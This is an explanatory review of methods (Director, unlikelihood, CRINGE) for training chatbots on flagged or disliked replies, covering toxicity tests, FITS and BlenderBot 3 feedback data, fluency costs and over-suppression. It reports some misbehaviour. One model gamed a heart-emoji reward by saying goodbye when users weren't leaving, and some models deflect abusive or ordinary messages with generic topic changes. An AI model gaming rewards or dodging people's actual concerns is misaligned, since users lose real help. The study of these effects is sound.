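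The decoding method may also have mattered. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which returns only the reply that the model ranks highest, so a toxic reply ranked second never appears. Zheng and colleagues sampled words at random from the most probable ones, so a toxic reply could still appear. If its probability were 5%, it would appear at least once in 25 attempts about 72% of the time. CRINGE and unlikelihood both push less as a flagged token becomes less probable, so they may not have made toxic replies rare enough for this test. Director can multiply the remaining probability by a very small number.

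The settings also favoured Director. Zheng and colleagues gave its classifier a weight of 10 during generation, twice the value Arora and colleagues had used for safety. For unlikelihood and CRINGE, they chose low penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2. They selected these values on validation data, but they were proposing a competing method.

The outside test was harder and used different settings, so its failure to reproduce the earlier ranking doesn't refute that ranking. The outside test may be the more relevant of the two for a developer whose chatbot samples its replies, as many do.

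### Larger and newer models

Arora and colleagues repeated their safety test with a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot. Director raised the share of safe replies from 56.1% to 86.2%, while PACER, the best of the guiding methods, raised it to 71.4%. Both the original model and Director were slightly less safe than their smaller versions. The researchers didn't include unlikelihood or CRINGE in this test.

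No study appears to have compared all three methods on a model newer than BlenderBot, and no outside group appears to have directly replicated the safety and contradiction tests. Recent research on toxicity tends to use other methods for comparison. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), which tested models up to Mistral-7B, compared its method with ordinary fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of replies that people have ranked) and a method for editing model weights. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) compared its method with three other published ones, including DExperts.

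In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) partially tested unlikelihood on a somewhat newer model. They continued training OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on text that included toxic Reddit posts. For the toxic passages, they compared ordinary likelihood training with the unlikelihood loss and with masking. Masking left the passages in the context but computed no loss on them, so the model processed them without being trained to imitate or avoid them.

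Masking and unlikelihood training both produced much less toxic text than likelihood training on all the text, and both made the model better at recognising toxicity. Masking did better than unlikelihood as the amount of toxic text grew.

A second experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what the penalty adds. The researchers trained the model on facts about fictitious authors and tried to stop it from writing their names. After likelihood training, names appeared in 34.3% of its answers. Masking the names during training reduced this to 4.1%, and penalising them reduced it to 1.5%. Most of the reduction came from no longer teaching the model to write the names. The safety comparison by Adolphs and colleagues cannot separate this kind of effect from that of the penalty.

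## Do the methods improve chatbots when the flags come from the people talking to them?

The methods do improve chatbots, but flags alone bring fairly small gains, and much of the improvement may come from the replies that people liked. Most of the evidence comes from two collections of conversations, one in which paid workers marked every reply and another in which users of a public chatbot marked about 4% of the replies.

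### Conversations with a task

Xu and colleagues built the first collection, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), to compare several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. They asked 152 workers what they would want help with from a chatbot with internet access, and collected 1,108 types of task. These included choosing gravel for a driveway and learning about small dogs that don't trigger allergies.

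Workers then picked a task and chatted with a bot. They marked each reply as good or bad, wrote what was wrong with the bad ones and chose a reason from a list. Depending on the reason, they then had to supply a better search query, the useful part of the search results, or a better reply. The bot searched again with the new query or read the selected passage. If the worker had written a better reply, it replaced the bot's. These corrections let even a poor bot get further into a task, so workers could judge it on the later steps too.

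FITS contains about 22,000 conversations with 158,000 labelled bot replies. Workers judged 52% of the replies in the first round's training data to be good.

### What each kind of feedback was worth

The researchers tried to improve BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, a chatbot of similar size that also searches the internet. SeeKeR first writes out the relevant information it has found, then bases its reply on it.

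They used the flags mainly to train Director's second output layer and a reward model that chose among the chatbot's candidate replies (reranking). They also trained the chatbot to predict the written complaints, adding special markers to distinguish them from replies. They used suggested replies, queries and passages as ordinary positive examples.

New conversations with workers gave these shares of good replies:

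| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Flags, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Flags, with Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Suggested replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Suggested queries, passages and replies | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Flags and all suggestions, with Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

With flags alone, Director gained 4.6 points on BlenderBot 2 and 6.2 on SeeKeR, and both gains were statistically significant. It beat reranking by less than two points each time.

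Flags did better than suggested replies for SeeKeR, which is a little surprising because a flag takes a user one click while a suggested reply takes some thought. For BlenderBot 2, suggested replies did better. Perhaps SeeKeR more often had a good continuation available for a classifier to pick out, whereas BlenderBot 2 needed examples of good replies. The two kinds of feedback also complement each other, since adding flags to the full set of suggestions gained another 5.0 points for BlenderBot 2 and 2.4 for SeeKeR.

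Director trained on flags alone gave more acceptable replies than the original models, but workers didn't rate its conversations higher overall. On a scale of 1 to 5, it scored 3.07 with BlenderBot 2 and 3.48 with SeeKeR, slightly below the original models' 3.09 and 3.52. Training on suggestions helped more. With BlenderBot 2, suggested replies alone raised the score to 3.37, and adding the other suggestions and the flags made almost no difference (3.38). With SeeKeR, suggested replies alone didn't help (3.47), but training on all the suggestions raised the score to 3.64 without flags and 3.73 with them.

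The choice of chatbot also mattered more than the feedback, as SeeKeR without any feedback beat BlenderBot 2 with all of it. The 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which learned from suggestions that workers had made to the smaller bots, did best, at 64.8%. Its size and other training data may also have helped, so we can't tell how much the suggestions contributed. But OPT-175B, the language model it was built on, reached only 43.0% when given a few examples instead of this training.

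### Unlikelihood and CRINGE on the same data

Adolphs and colleagues later trained BlenderBot 2 on the FITS flags with all three methods. They measured only F1, the word overlap with replies that people had written:

| Model | Familiar topics | Unseen topics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Reranking | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| Director | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Director, shared output layer | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
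| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

CRINGE leads by only 0.3 points on the average, which also includes the validation examples. On unseen topics, unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE score about the same, and a second round of CRINGE scores lower than both. A developer whose users keep bringing up new subjects might reasonably stop after one round.

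Such small gaps in F1, including CRINGE's lead of 0.3 points, don't establish which method people would prefer. In the original FITS experiments, even a gap of 0.7 points didn't match workers' judgments. Director with flags alone had a higher F1 on familiar topics (16.2) than training on suggested replies (15.5), but workers judged more replies good after training on the suggestions.

A more serious gap is that no model in the table learned from the positively marked replies alone. Unlikelihood and CRINGE both include likelihood training on those replies, which make up about half the data. Some, possibly most, of the rise from 14.9 to 17.8 may have come from imitating good replies rather than avoiding bad ones.

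The nearest substitute is the model that Xu and colleagues trained on suggested replies and, optionally, the bot's own good replies. It scored 15.5 on familiar topics and 17.0 on unseen ones, below unlikelihood and CRINGE. This is weak evidence that training on the bad replies helped, because the two teams' training also differed in other ways.

### Turning complaints into better replies

Few users will write a better reply every time the bot gets something wrong, but many may say what annoyed them. Shi and colleagues tried to recover the missing information from those complaints with a procedure called JUICER. To imitate sparse feedback, they kept the flags and suggested replies for only 20% of the bot replies in the first FITS training set. They kept all the written complaints, since these are part of the conversation.

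The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled replies, and use it to label the others as good or bad.
2. Train a second model, the reply corrector, to rewrite a bad reply after reading the conversation and the complaint.
3. Have the corrector write 60 versions of each bad reply and keep the one that the classifier rates highest. If the classifier rejects all of them, skip the example.
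4. Train the chatbot on the good replies and the corrected ones.

People had written only 1,376 corrections for the corrector to learn from. The researchers found more examples in conversations where the bot gave a bad reply, received a complaint and then gave a good reply. Adding these raised the corrector's F1 on validation data from 17.1 to 21.4. Including the complaints in the corrector's input also helped, raising F1 on the main test set from 18.4 to 20.2.

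For the bot that answered "good night" with a remark about science fiction, the corrector's versions included "Have a good night!", which the user's complaint had more or less supplied. A complaint such as "You are talking nonsense!" identifies a bad reply but is little help in writing a good one. The researchers therefore compared each complaint with the bot's next reply, and if the two were similar in meaning, they assumed the complaint was specific enough for a model to act on. About 62% of cases passed this test.

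Workers judged 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's replies good before this training. Training on the available fifth of the suggested replies raised the figure to 39.4%, and JUICER raised it to 41.9%. When the researchers also trained Director on the bad replies, the figure reached 45.5%, close to the 47.0% Director had achieved with every flag and suggestion in the training set.

The gain from 41.9% to 45.5% is the closest FITS comes to isolating the value of the bad replies, because both chatbots had the same good and corrected replies available. But Director also adds a classifier that influences every word and learns from good replies too, so we can't attribute the whole 3.6-point gain to the bad replies.

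Having a correction for each bad reply can also help reduce the assignment problem. In a variant of Director, the researchers labelled a word in a bad reply as good if it also occurred in the correction. In the reply about watermelons and Harry Styles, the remark about watermelons would no longer count against the model. This variant reached 47.8%. The gain was smaller when they didn't filter out vague complaints, from 44.6% to 45.5%, so the benefit is plausible but not well established.

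All of this assumes that a complaint follows every bad reply, as it did only because the workers had to write one.

### A public chatbot

BlenderBot 3 let Meta test flags from people who were using a chatbot by choice. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022. Thirty-one per cent of users reacted to at least one reply. They liked 51,338 replies and disliked slightly more, but about 96% of the bot's replies received neither reaction.

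The team trained a reward model on the users' flags, paid workers' judgements of about 23,000 messages, and existing safety datasets, then used it to label the remaining replies. They trained the chatbot with the likelihood loss on the good replies and the CRINGE loss on the bad ones. A later section discusses how far the users' flags could be trusted.

The team first compared ways of using the deployment data on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. The first column of figures is the share of new replies that the reward model judged good, and F1 measures overlap with replies written by members of the research lab:

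| Deployment data used in training | Judged good | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All messages from users | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All replies from the bot | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Replies that users flagged or liked | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Good and bad replies, labelled by a reward model trained only on users' reactions | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Good replies only, labelled by the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
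| Good and bad replies, labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

(The paper's text gives 90.4% for the second round as well. This is probably a slip, since it calls that result the best and repeats the figure for one round.)

Training directly on the users' reactions did little to improve the reward model's score and lowered F1. The reactions helped much more as examples of what people like and dislike, used to train a reward model that could label all the other replies. Adding the paid workers' judgements and the safety data produced a further, smaller gain.

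### Did the bad replies help?

The table includes the control that the FITS comparison lacked, a model trained on good replies alone. Training on good replies raised the reward model's score from 83.3% to 90.3%, and adding the bad ones raised it only to 90.4%. Most of the gain in F1, however, came from the bad replies. F1 rose by 0.12 with the good replies and by another 0.84 when the bad ones were added.

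Neither measure is conclusive. The reward model had selected the good replies, so a chatbot that imitates them should score well with it. F1 is independent of the reward model, but it gave misleading results for two models on FITS. The researchers didn't ask people to compare these two versions. The bad replies most likely helped a little, on top of a larger gain from the good ones.

The second round added 4.1 points to the reward model's score, but no second round used only good replies. The chatbot's new good replies could have produced much of that gain, particularly since the reward model also selected them.

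### The full-sized model

The team then applied the procedure to the 175-billion-parameter model, with three rounds of training, and called the result BlenderBot 3x. Paid workers judged replies in 213 conversations from the deployment, all with safe contexts and none used to train the reward model. They rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good, compared with 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three, so the share of bad replies fell by more than half.

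Some faults took more rounds to reduce than others. Off-topic replies dropped from 3.2% to 1.3% after the first round, while nonsensical replies rose from 4.6% to 6.0% before falling to 2.5% after the third.

Members of the public also tried both models, in 957 conversations. They liked 3.47% of the new model's replies, compared with 2.12% of the old one's, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. If the conversations were split evenly and were about as long as the earlier ones, each model received only 80 or 90 dislikes. In that case, the fall in dislikes could easily be chance, but the rise in likes is too large for that. Users flagged slightly more of the new model's replies as nonsense (0.52%, compared with 0.38%).

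This is good evidence that a developer can improve a chatbot by training it on its own conversations with the public. It is weaker evidence for the CRINGE loss, because the full-sized model also benefited from cleaned-up text, an updated safety classifier for labelling and hand-written rules for spotting poor replies, and the team didn't train a model of this size on good replies alone.

### Newer work with real users

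Researchers have since trained much stronger models on reactions from the public, generally with other losses. Two projects at Meta relied mainly on positive signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emojis that people attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

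In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in training increased their number by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased it by 28%. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the larger increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model trained with the larger weight began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

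*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs down, but used only the predictions of thumbs up and of whether the user would continue the conversation, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, because users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in live tests, but higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean better replies, and thumbs down weren't used directly in training.

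Written feedback may be the richer source. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and added feedback or a clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the replies that had drawn such feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals.

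An AI judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The Llama model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after it. However, a version that rewrote the replies without seeing the feedback still won 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had written. (The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so the feedback was about somewhat different text, which may have made it less useful.)

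Their experiments also support using bad replies, since training on only the preferred replies did worse than training on the pairs. But the data needed heavy filtering. When the researchers kept rewrites that a reward model would have rejected, the average gain on standard benchmarks fell from 17.7 points to 3.3.

A user's reaction can be misleading even when it is read correctly. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on tasks that simulated users seemed satisfied with. In one customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the bot had done what they asked, and 80 per cent of the examples it learned from were failures for which a customer had thanked it.

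Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message to work out which words were at fault. The model computes the probability of each token in its earlier reply twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message included in the prompt. The training signal for the token is

A = log p(token, with the follow-up) − log p(token, without it)

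Training makes a token more probable if its signal A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Suppose that the user in the running example answers "That's a cruel thing to say". If reading this complaint lowers the model's probability for "funny" from 0.40 to 0.02, A is log(0.02/0.40), about −3.0. "That" might have a probability of 0.05 with or without the complaint, so its signal would be 0 and training wouldn't push its probability up or down. The penalty on "funny" shrinks as the model's usual probability for it approaches the one it gives after reading the complaint, so training doesn't lower it without limit.

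This addresses the assignment problem much more directly than penalising every word of a flagged reply, but it needs a model that understands the complaint. The researchers trained several models on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations without any flags. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following precise instructions. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These benchmark scores don't show whether the people who write such complaints would notice an improvement.

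## How much fluency does the penalty cost?

The three methods reduce fluency only a little at the settings researchers chose for their published chatbots, and some of the trained models predict good replies better than the model they started from. Fluency falls further as the penalty weight increases, and training can collapse if nothing keeps the model close to ordinary text.

A model loses fluency if it predicts good text less well, which raises its perplexity, or if it writes visibly broken sentences. These don't always happen together. In one safety example from Arora and colleagues, Director's reply ended "I'm not sure if he's a troll or not.?" Perplexity is calculated on good text, so it doesn't measure errors like that stray question mark in the model's own replies.

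### Where the loss comes from

Some of the drop in fluency depends on where the removed probability goes. Unlikelihood spreads it across every other token, and CRINGE moves it to one of the model's own top predictions. Neither method includes a check that the replacement word fits the sentence.

Common words are another source, because they occur in nearly every flagged reply. Suppose a comma is correct at some point in a sentence, and it occurs there in n good replies and m flagged ones. Likelihood training and the unlikelihood penalty then act on the same probability p, and the total loss is

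−n log p − αm log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = n/(n + αm). With equal numbers of good and flagged replies and α at 1, a comma that should have a probability near 1 settles at 0.5. It settles at 0.91 if α is 0.1, and at 0.99 if α is 0.01. CRINGE gives the same result when only one other token is plausible, because the two losses are then identical. A real model usually does better, because flagged replies tend to differ from good ones before the comma. It can learn, for example, to lower the comma's probability only after an insult. Still, the penalty also falls on words that nobody objected to, which limits how high α can go.

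Director doesn't penalise the language model's own probabilities, so it avoids this problem in its first output layer. But its two output layers share a transformer, and changes to it that help the second layer recognise bad replies may make the first layer's predictions worse.

### Raising the penalty weight

The clearest evidence on α comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, who penalised words that a chatbot overused. Before this training, the most frequent words made up 49.1% of the chatbot's replies, compared with 40.0% of human text in ConvAI2.

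| Penalty weight α | Perplexity | F1 | Share of the most frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11.4 | 19.9 | 49.1% |
| 1 | 11.4 | 20.0 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 45.9% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 43.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 17.4 | 39.9% |

The first two increases in α barely reduced fluency. At α = 1,000, the chatbot used common words about as often as people do, which was the aim, but it was clearly worse at predicting what people write.

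These weights look enormous because each token's penalty is also multiplied by a small number. That number is the word's share of the model's text times the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the word's share of human text. For a word that makes up 5% of the model's text and 4% of human text, it is 0.05 × log 1.25, or about 0.011. An α of 1,000 gives that word a total weight of about 11, and an α of 10 gives it 0.11. The numbers in the table don't apply to penalties on flagged replies, for which Adolphs and colleagues tried unlikelihood weights between 0.1 and 5.

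Li and colleagues also collected about 200 judgements per model on which of two chatbots people would rather talk to for a long conversation. People significantly preferred the versions with α at 10 and 100 to the original, but not those with α at 1 or 1,000. They preferred the α = 100 version even though it had a higher perplexity and a lower F1 than the original. A small rise in perplexity may be worth accepting, and may hardly be a drawback if the original wrote predictable but dull replies.

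How much fluency drops also depends on what training penalises. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations based on encyclopedia passages, penalising repeats within a reply left perplexity at 8.3. Penalising words copied from the context raised it to 8.8 and lowered F1 from 36.8 to 34.6. Copying is often appropriate in this dataset, since 16% of the word sequences in human replies also occur in the context.

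### Perplexity on the FITS conversations

Adolphs and colleagues measured perplexity for all three methods on FITS, the conversations in which paid workers marked every reply. The averages include the validation examples:

| Model | Perplexity, average | Perplexity, familiar topics | Perplexity, unseen topics | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
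| CRINGE, one round | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 10.8 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| Director | 9.4 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 16.8 |
| Director, shared output layer | 11.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 17.5 |

Unlikelihood, Director and one round of CRINGE all end up with lower perplexity than the starting model. The improvement probably comes from the likelihood training that accompanies the penalty rather than from the penalty itself. BlenderBot 2 had never trained on these conversations, and the good replies showed it what people ask for in them and what an answer looks like. A penalty on bad replies doesn't provide that information.

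The original FITS experiments support this. When Xu and colleagues trained the same chatbot on suggested replies with no penalty, its perplexity fell further, to 8.0 on both familiar and unseen topics. But the gap between 8.0 and 9.1 doesn't measure how much the unlikelihood penalty harms fluency. People wrote both the suggested replies and the reference replies, so training on the suggested replies had an advantage whether or not a penalty does harm.

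The improvement is also much smaller on unseen topics. Unlikelihood lowered perplexity by 1.3 on familiar topics but only by 0.3 on unseen ones, where one round of CRINGE raised it slightly and a second raised it to 11.6. This means the geometric mean probability of a correct token on unseen topics fell from 0.108 in the starting model to 0.086. F1 on those topics also fell in the second round, so the extra round seems to have made the model worse there by both measures. The new positive examples in that round are the chatbot's own replies, and training on them probably concentrates its probability on phrases it already tends to use, leaving less for other ways people might word a reply.

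### Why F1 gives a different order

The two CRINGE models have the best F1 scores, but unlikelihood has the best perplexity and two rounds of CRINGE has the second worst. The shared version of Director has the worst perplexity, worse than the untrained chatbot's, but ties with unlikelihood on F1.

F1 and perplexity measure different things. Suppose the human reply in the running example is "That is sad". One model gives "sad" a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.25, but both rank it first. If each model writes its most probable token, both write "sad" and get the same F1. Yet the perplexity on that token is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second. Training can therefore spread probability over many poor alternatives without changing the replies, at least when the chatbot always writes its most probable token. Replies would be more likely to get worse if the chatbot sampled its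 words at random.

F1 can also fall while perplexity stays the same. When Li and colleagues left their original chatbot unchanged but used nucleus sampling, drawing each word at random from the most likely words that together hold half the probability, F1 fell from 19.9 to 16.0. Perplexity was still 11.4, because the model's probabilities hadn't changed. To find out how much a penalty harms fluency, a developer needs both measures, and preferably human readers too.

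### What the second output layer costs

Arora and colleagues saw a slight rise in perplexity in some experiments with Director. They suggested that larger models might not show this rise, but they didn't test the idea. On FITS, perplexity fell from 10.0 to 9.4, but the good replies also trained the language-model layer, which may have masked a small increase from sharing one transformer.

The shared output layer probably creates a more direct conflict because it has only one logit per token for both tasks. "Sad" and some rare but harmless word might be words that should both get a classifier score of 0.9. Equal scores require equal logits, which also make the two words equally probable, although "sad" should be far more probable. Training has to compromise between the two tasks, which would explain the perplexity of 11.8.

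Freezing the language model keeps its perplexity unchanged, but the replies can still get worse. With the frozen version, F1 fell from 17.1 to 16.6 in the contradiction test and from 11.7 to 11.0 in the repetition test. The standard version did slightly better in both. The classifier still influences every word during generation, and a weaker classifier may lead the model to choose worse ones. The differences are small, but they give no reason to think that freezing the language model improves Director's replies.

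### Do the gradients explode?

The unlikelihood penalty's pushes on the logits are bounded, as the earlier derivation showed, although Mu and colleagues and *Negative Self-Distillation* both warn that the penalty can make gradients explode. The appendix to *Negative Self-Distillation* derives the same bounded push on the flagged logit. The penalty can still outweigh likelihood training. When a comma has probability 0.99 and α is 1, the penalty's pushes are 99 times as large as those from likelihood training, so a small α is sensible.

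The ratio of the penalty's gradient to the likelihood gradient may well matter more than their absolute size. Adolphs and colleagues, like most developers, trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. If every gradient became ten times smaller, Adam would take nearly the same steps. The researchers also used gradient clipping, which shortens the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit (10 in their safety and contradiction experiments, 0.1 on FITS). Clipping prevents a single batch from dominating, but it doesn't change the gradient's direction, so it can't correct the balance between the penalty and likelihood training.

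Bounded pushes can also do a lot of damage. Suppose the comma again has probability 0.99, one other plausible token has 0.01, and only the penalty is applied, in steps of size 1. The comma's probability falls to 0.93, then 0.68, then 0.35, at which point the model is more likely to leave out the comma than to write it. Real steps are much smaller, but a training run has thousands of them, and commas occur in most replies.

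Mu and colleagues used a very weak penalty and also trained models on the correct solutions alone, so their results show the penalty's effect. The scores are for solving mathematics problems, so they measure fluency only indirectly. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smaller model solved 26.2% of the problems without the penalty and 25.6% with it, and the larger one solved 38.8% without it and 37.0% with it. After further reinforcement learning, the penalty no longer looked harmful. The smaller model solved 28.4% without it and 29.0% with it, and the larger one solved 41.3% either way.

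A slightly stronger penalty gave erratic results. On the 2025 AIME, the smaller model solved 27.1% of the problems without the penalty, 26.7% with α at 0.0001, 15.0% at 0.0003 and 24.8% at 0.0005. The score was lowest at 0.0003 even though the penalty was stronger at 0.0005, which could be due to unstable training or chance differences between runs.

### When training collapses

*Negative Self-Distillation* provides the best evidence that a bounded gradient isn't enough to prevent collapse. Its penalty fades for tokens the model is nearly certain of, and a gate limits the penalty to tokens that a prompt for careless reasoning makes more probable. The method uses no positive examples and relies on a separate term to keep the model near its original state. Without that term, training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed after about 120 steps.

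Before the collapse, the model's distance from the original swung sharply up and down. The gate had been letting through more and more of the penalty, then suddenly let through very little. This makes sense because the gate compares two frozen copies of the original model. Once the model has drifted far enough, it writes text that is unlikely under both copies, and comparing them no longer helps much to identify which words reflect careless reasoning.

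The plain unlikelihood loss can fail as well, as Jiang and colleagues found when they set the learning rate too high.

In all of these failures, the negative updates outweighed whatever was counteracting them. Wang and colleagues, who tracked negative updates through whole training runs, suggest what that might be. In direct preference optimisation, which uses ranked pairs of replies, the updates from preferred replies at first moved the model towards the answers it would eventually give to a new set of prompts, while those from rejected replies opposed that movement. Later in training the two swapped roles. In both phases, removing the opposing updates lowered the quality of the model's answers. Good replies therefore seem to remain useful for restraining the negative updates even after the model has learned most of what it can from them.

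The researchers also tried shifting weight gradually from the preferred to the rejected replies. This gave better results than constant weights in each of their comparisons for direct preference optimisation. It suggests that a constant α may not be the best choice, although they didn't test unlikelihood or CRINGE.

### Keeping the model fluent

The most common way to protect fluency is to train on good text alongside the flagged replies, and all three methods do this. The good text should cover more than the flagged subject. In the contradiction test, for example, Adolphs and colleagues combined the labelled replies with Reddit discussions and general conversations, so that training on ordinary chat kept correcting any damage to common words.

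Adolphs and colleagues note that removing a fault such as contradiction can lower performance on other conversations, and that both α and the number of training rounds control this trade-off. Choosing α therefore partly means deciding how much loss in performance is acceptable.

Early stopping helps only if the developer monitors the right quantity. Arora and colleagues monitored the average of the classifier loss and the language-model loss, and ended training when that average stopped improving. If they had monitored only the classifier loss, training could have continued while the language model's predictions got worse.

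The remaining option is to penalise distance from the original model directly. For each token the model writes, *Negative Self-Distillation* adds

0.01 · p(original) · log(p(original)/p)

where p is the model's current probability for the token. A weight of 0.01 sounds negligible, but the main penalty is weak too. Suppose the original model gave a token a probability of 0.90 and training has lowered it to 0.45. This term then pushes the token's logit up by about 0.005. The main penalty pushes it down by more than that only if the careless prompt raises the token's probability by at least 5 percentage points. Ordinary words rarely differ that much between the two prompts, so they tend to recover.

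The gate alone would not protect them as well. The researchers divided tokens into those that carry the mathematics and those that only reflect a writing style. The gate still gave the average style token 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as the average mathematical token.

The term that keeps the model close to the original can also work against the training, because the original wrote the replies that people flagged. If "funny" had a probability of 0.40 before training, the term pushes that probability back up whenever the model writes the word. Making the term stronger to protect commas also protects "funny", so the developer has to find a weight that preserves the grammar but still lets training remove the fault.

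## When does the penalty also suppress acceptable replies?

A penalty suppresses acceptable replies when harmless words or topics occur mostly in flagged text, because training then has few acceptable examples of them to offset the penalty. Similarly, a model taught one safe answer may start giving it everywhere. Unlike a loss of fluency, over-suppression leaves sentences well formed. If someone writes "My dog died yesterday" and the bot answers "I'm sorry. What do you do for work?", the reply is grammatical, but most people would have said something about the dog.

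### Which words the penalty hits

Suppose the bot had answered "Your dog was stupid" and the user flagged that. Only "stupid" is objectionable, but all three methods apply the flag to every token. The table shows how hard each method's first training step pushes down on each token, using invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Likely alternative | Unlikelihood | CRINGE | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
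| Your | 0.10 | I (0.30) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| dog | 0.80 | pet (0.10) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| was | 0.60 | is (0.20) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| stupid | 0.05 | lucky (0.15) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The CRINGE column assumes that the program draws the alternative in the third column. Director's pushes act on the raw scores of its second output layer. These pushes are equal here because the push on a flagged token equals its classifier score, and an untrained classifier gives every token a score of about 0.5.

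"Stupid" receives only 3% of the total push on these four words under unlikelihood, 12% under CRINGE and 25% under Director. Unlikelihood pushes sixteen times as hard on "dog" as on "stupid", only because the model gave "dog" a higher probability.

Likelihood training on good replies can offset the penalty on harmless words. It does this more for "your" and "was", which occur in good replies on every subject, than for "dog", which depends on good replies about dogs. The risk of suppressing acceptable replies is greatest for subjects that people bring up mainly to provoke the bot. If nearly all the labelled replies that name a certain religion are insults, a model can lower its loss by never naming that religion.

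With Director, a high classifier weight γ can turn a word's mild association with flagged replies into a large penalty. Suppose people flagged 40% of the labelled replies that begin "Your dog" and 10% of those that begin "Your pet". The classifier scores then settle at about 0.6 for "dog" and 0.9 for "pet". At γ = 1, "dog" loses a third of its probability relative to "pet". At γ = 5, its relative probability falls by a factor of 7.6, so if "dog" was originally eight times as likely as "pet", it is now only slightly more likely.

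### Polite replies to abuse

The sample replies in the CRINGE and Director papers give some idea of what this looks like in practice. In one example from Adolphs and colleagues, the writer hates some people and hopes they die. The Director and CRINGE models gave almost the same reply: they were sorry to hear it, and did the writer have any hobbies as a distraction? When a message called someone a pig, the CRINGE model was sorry the writer felt that way, hoped they would feel better soon and offered to talk. An obscene remark drew the question about pets quoted earlier. (Director did worse on that one, since its reply contained obscenities of its own.)

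In the paper by Arora and colleagues, Director's replies are often conciliatory, and some have little to do with the message. When a Wikipedia editor announced that they were giving up editing and told an administrator that he didn't deserve his position, Director answered "Thank you for the offer" and said it had neither the time nor the inclination, although nobody had offered anything. The researchers acknowledge that such replies can look generic or off topic compared with the original model's toxic ones, but suggest that replying this way might be a good strategy.

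Someone shouting obscenities has little claim to a relevant answer, and changing the subject may calm things down. Changing the subject is harder to justify with the writer who hates some people, because a good listener would probably ask what had happened. Asking about hobbies instead is safe but prevents that conversation.

Director and the CRINGE model also change the subject in ordinary chat. In one conversation from the contradiction test, a speaker who had spent hours in traffic said that flying would be much better. The original model stayed on the subject, but Director asked what else the speaker liked to do in their free time. The CRINGE model with two rounds of training agreed that flying would be peaceful, then asked what the speaker did for work.

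The original model had the same habit, so the penalty may not be the cause. In another conversation, it answered a question about a theft and then asked what the other person liked to do in their free time. Adolphs and colleagues also required every reply to be at least 20 tokens long, and a question about hobbies or work is an easy way to lengthen a short reply.

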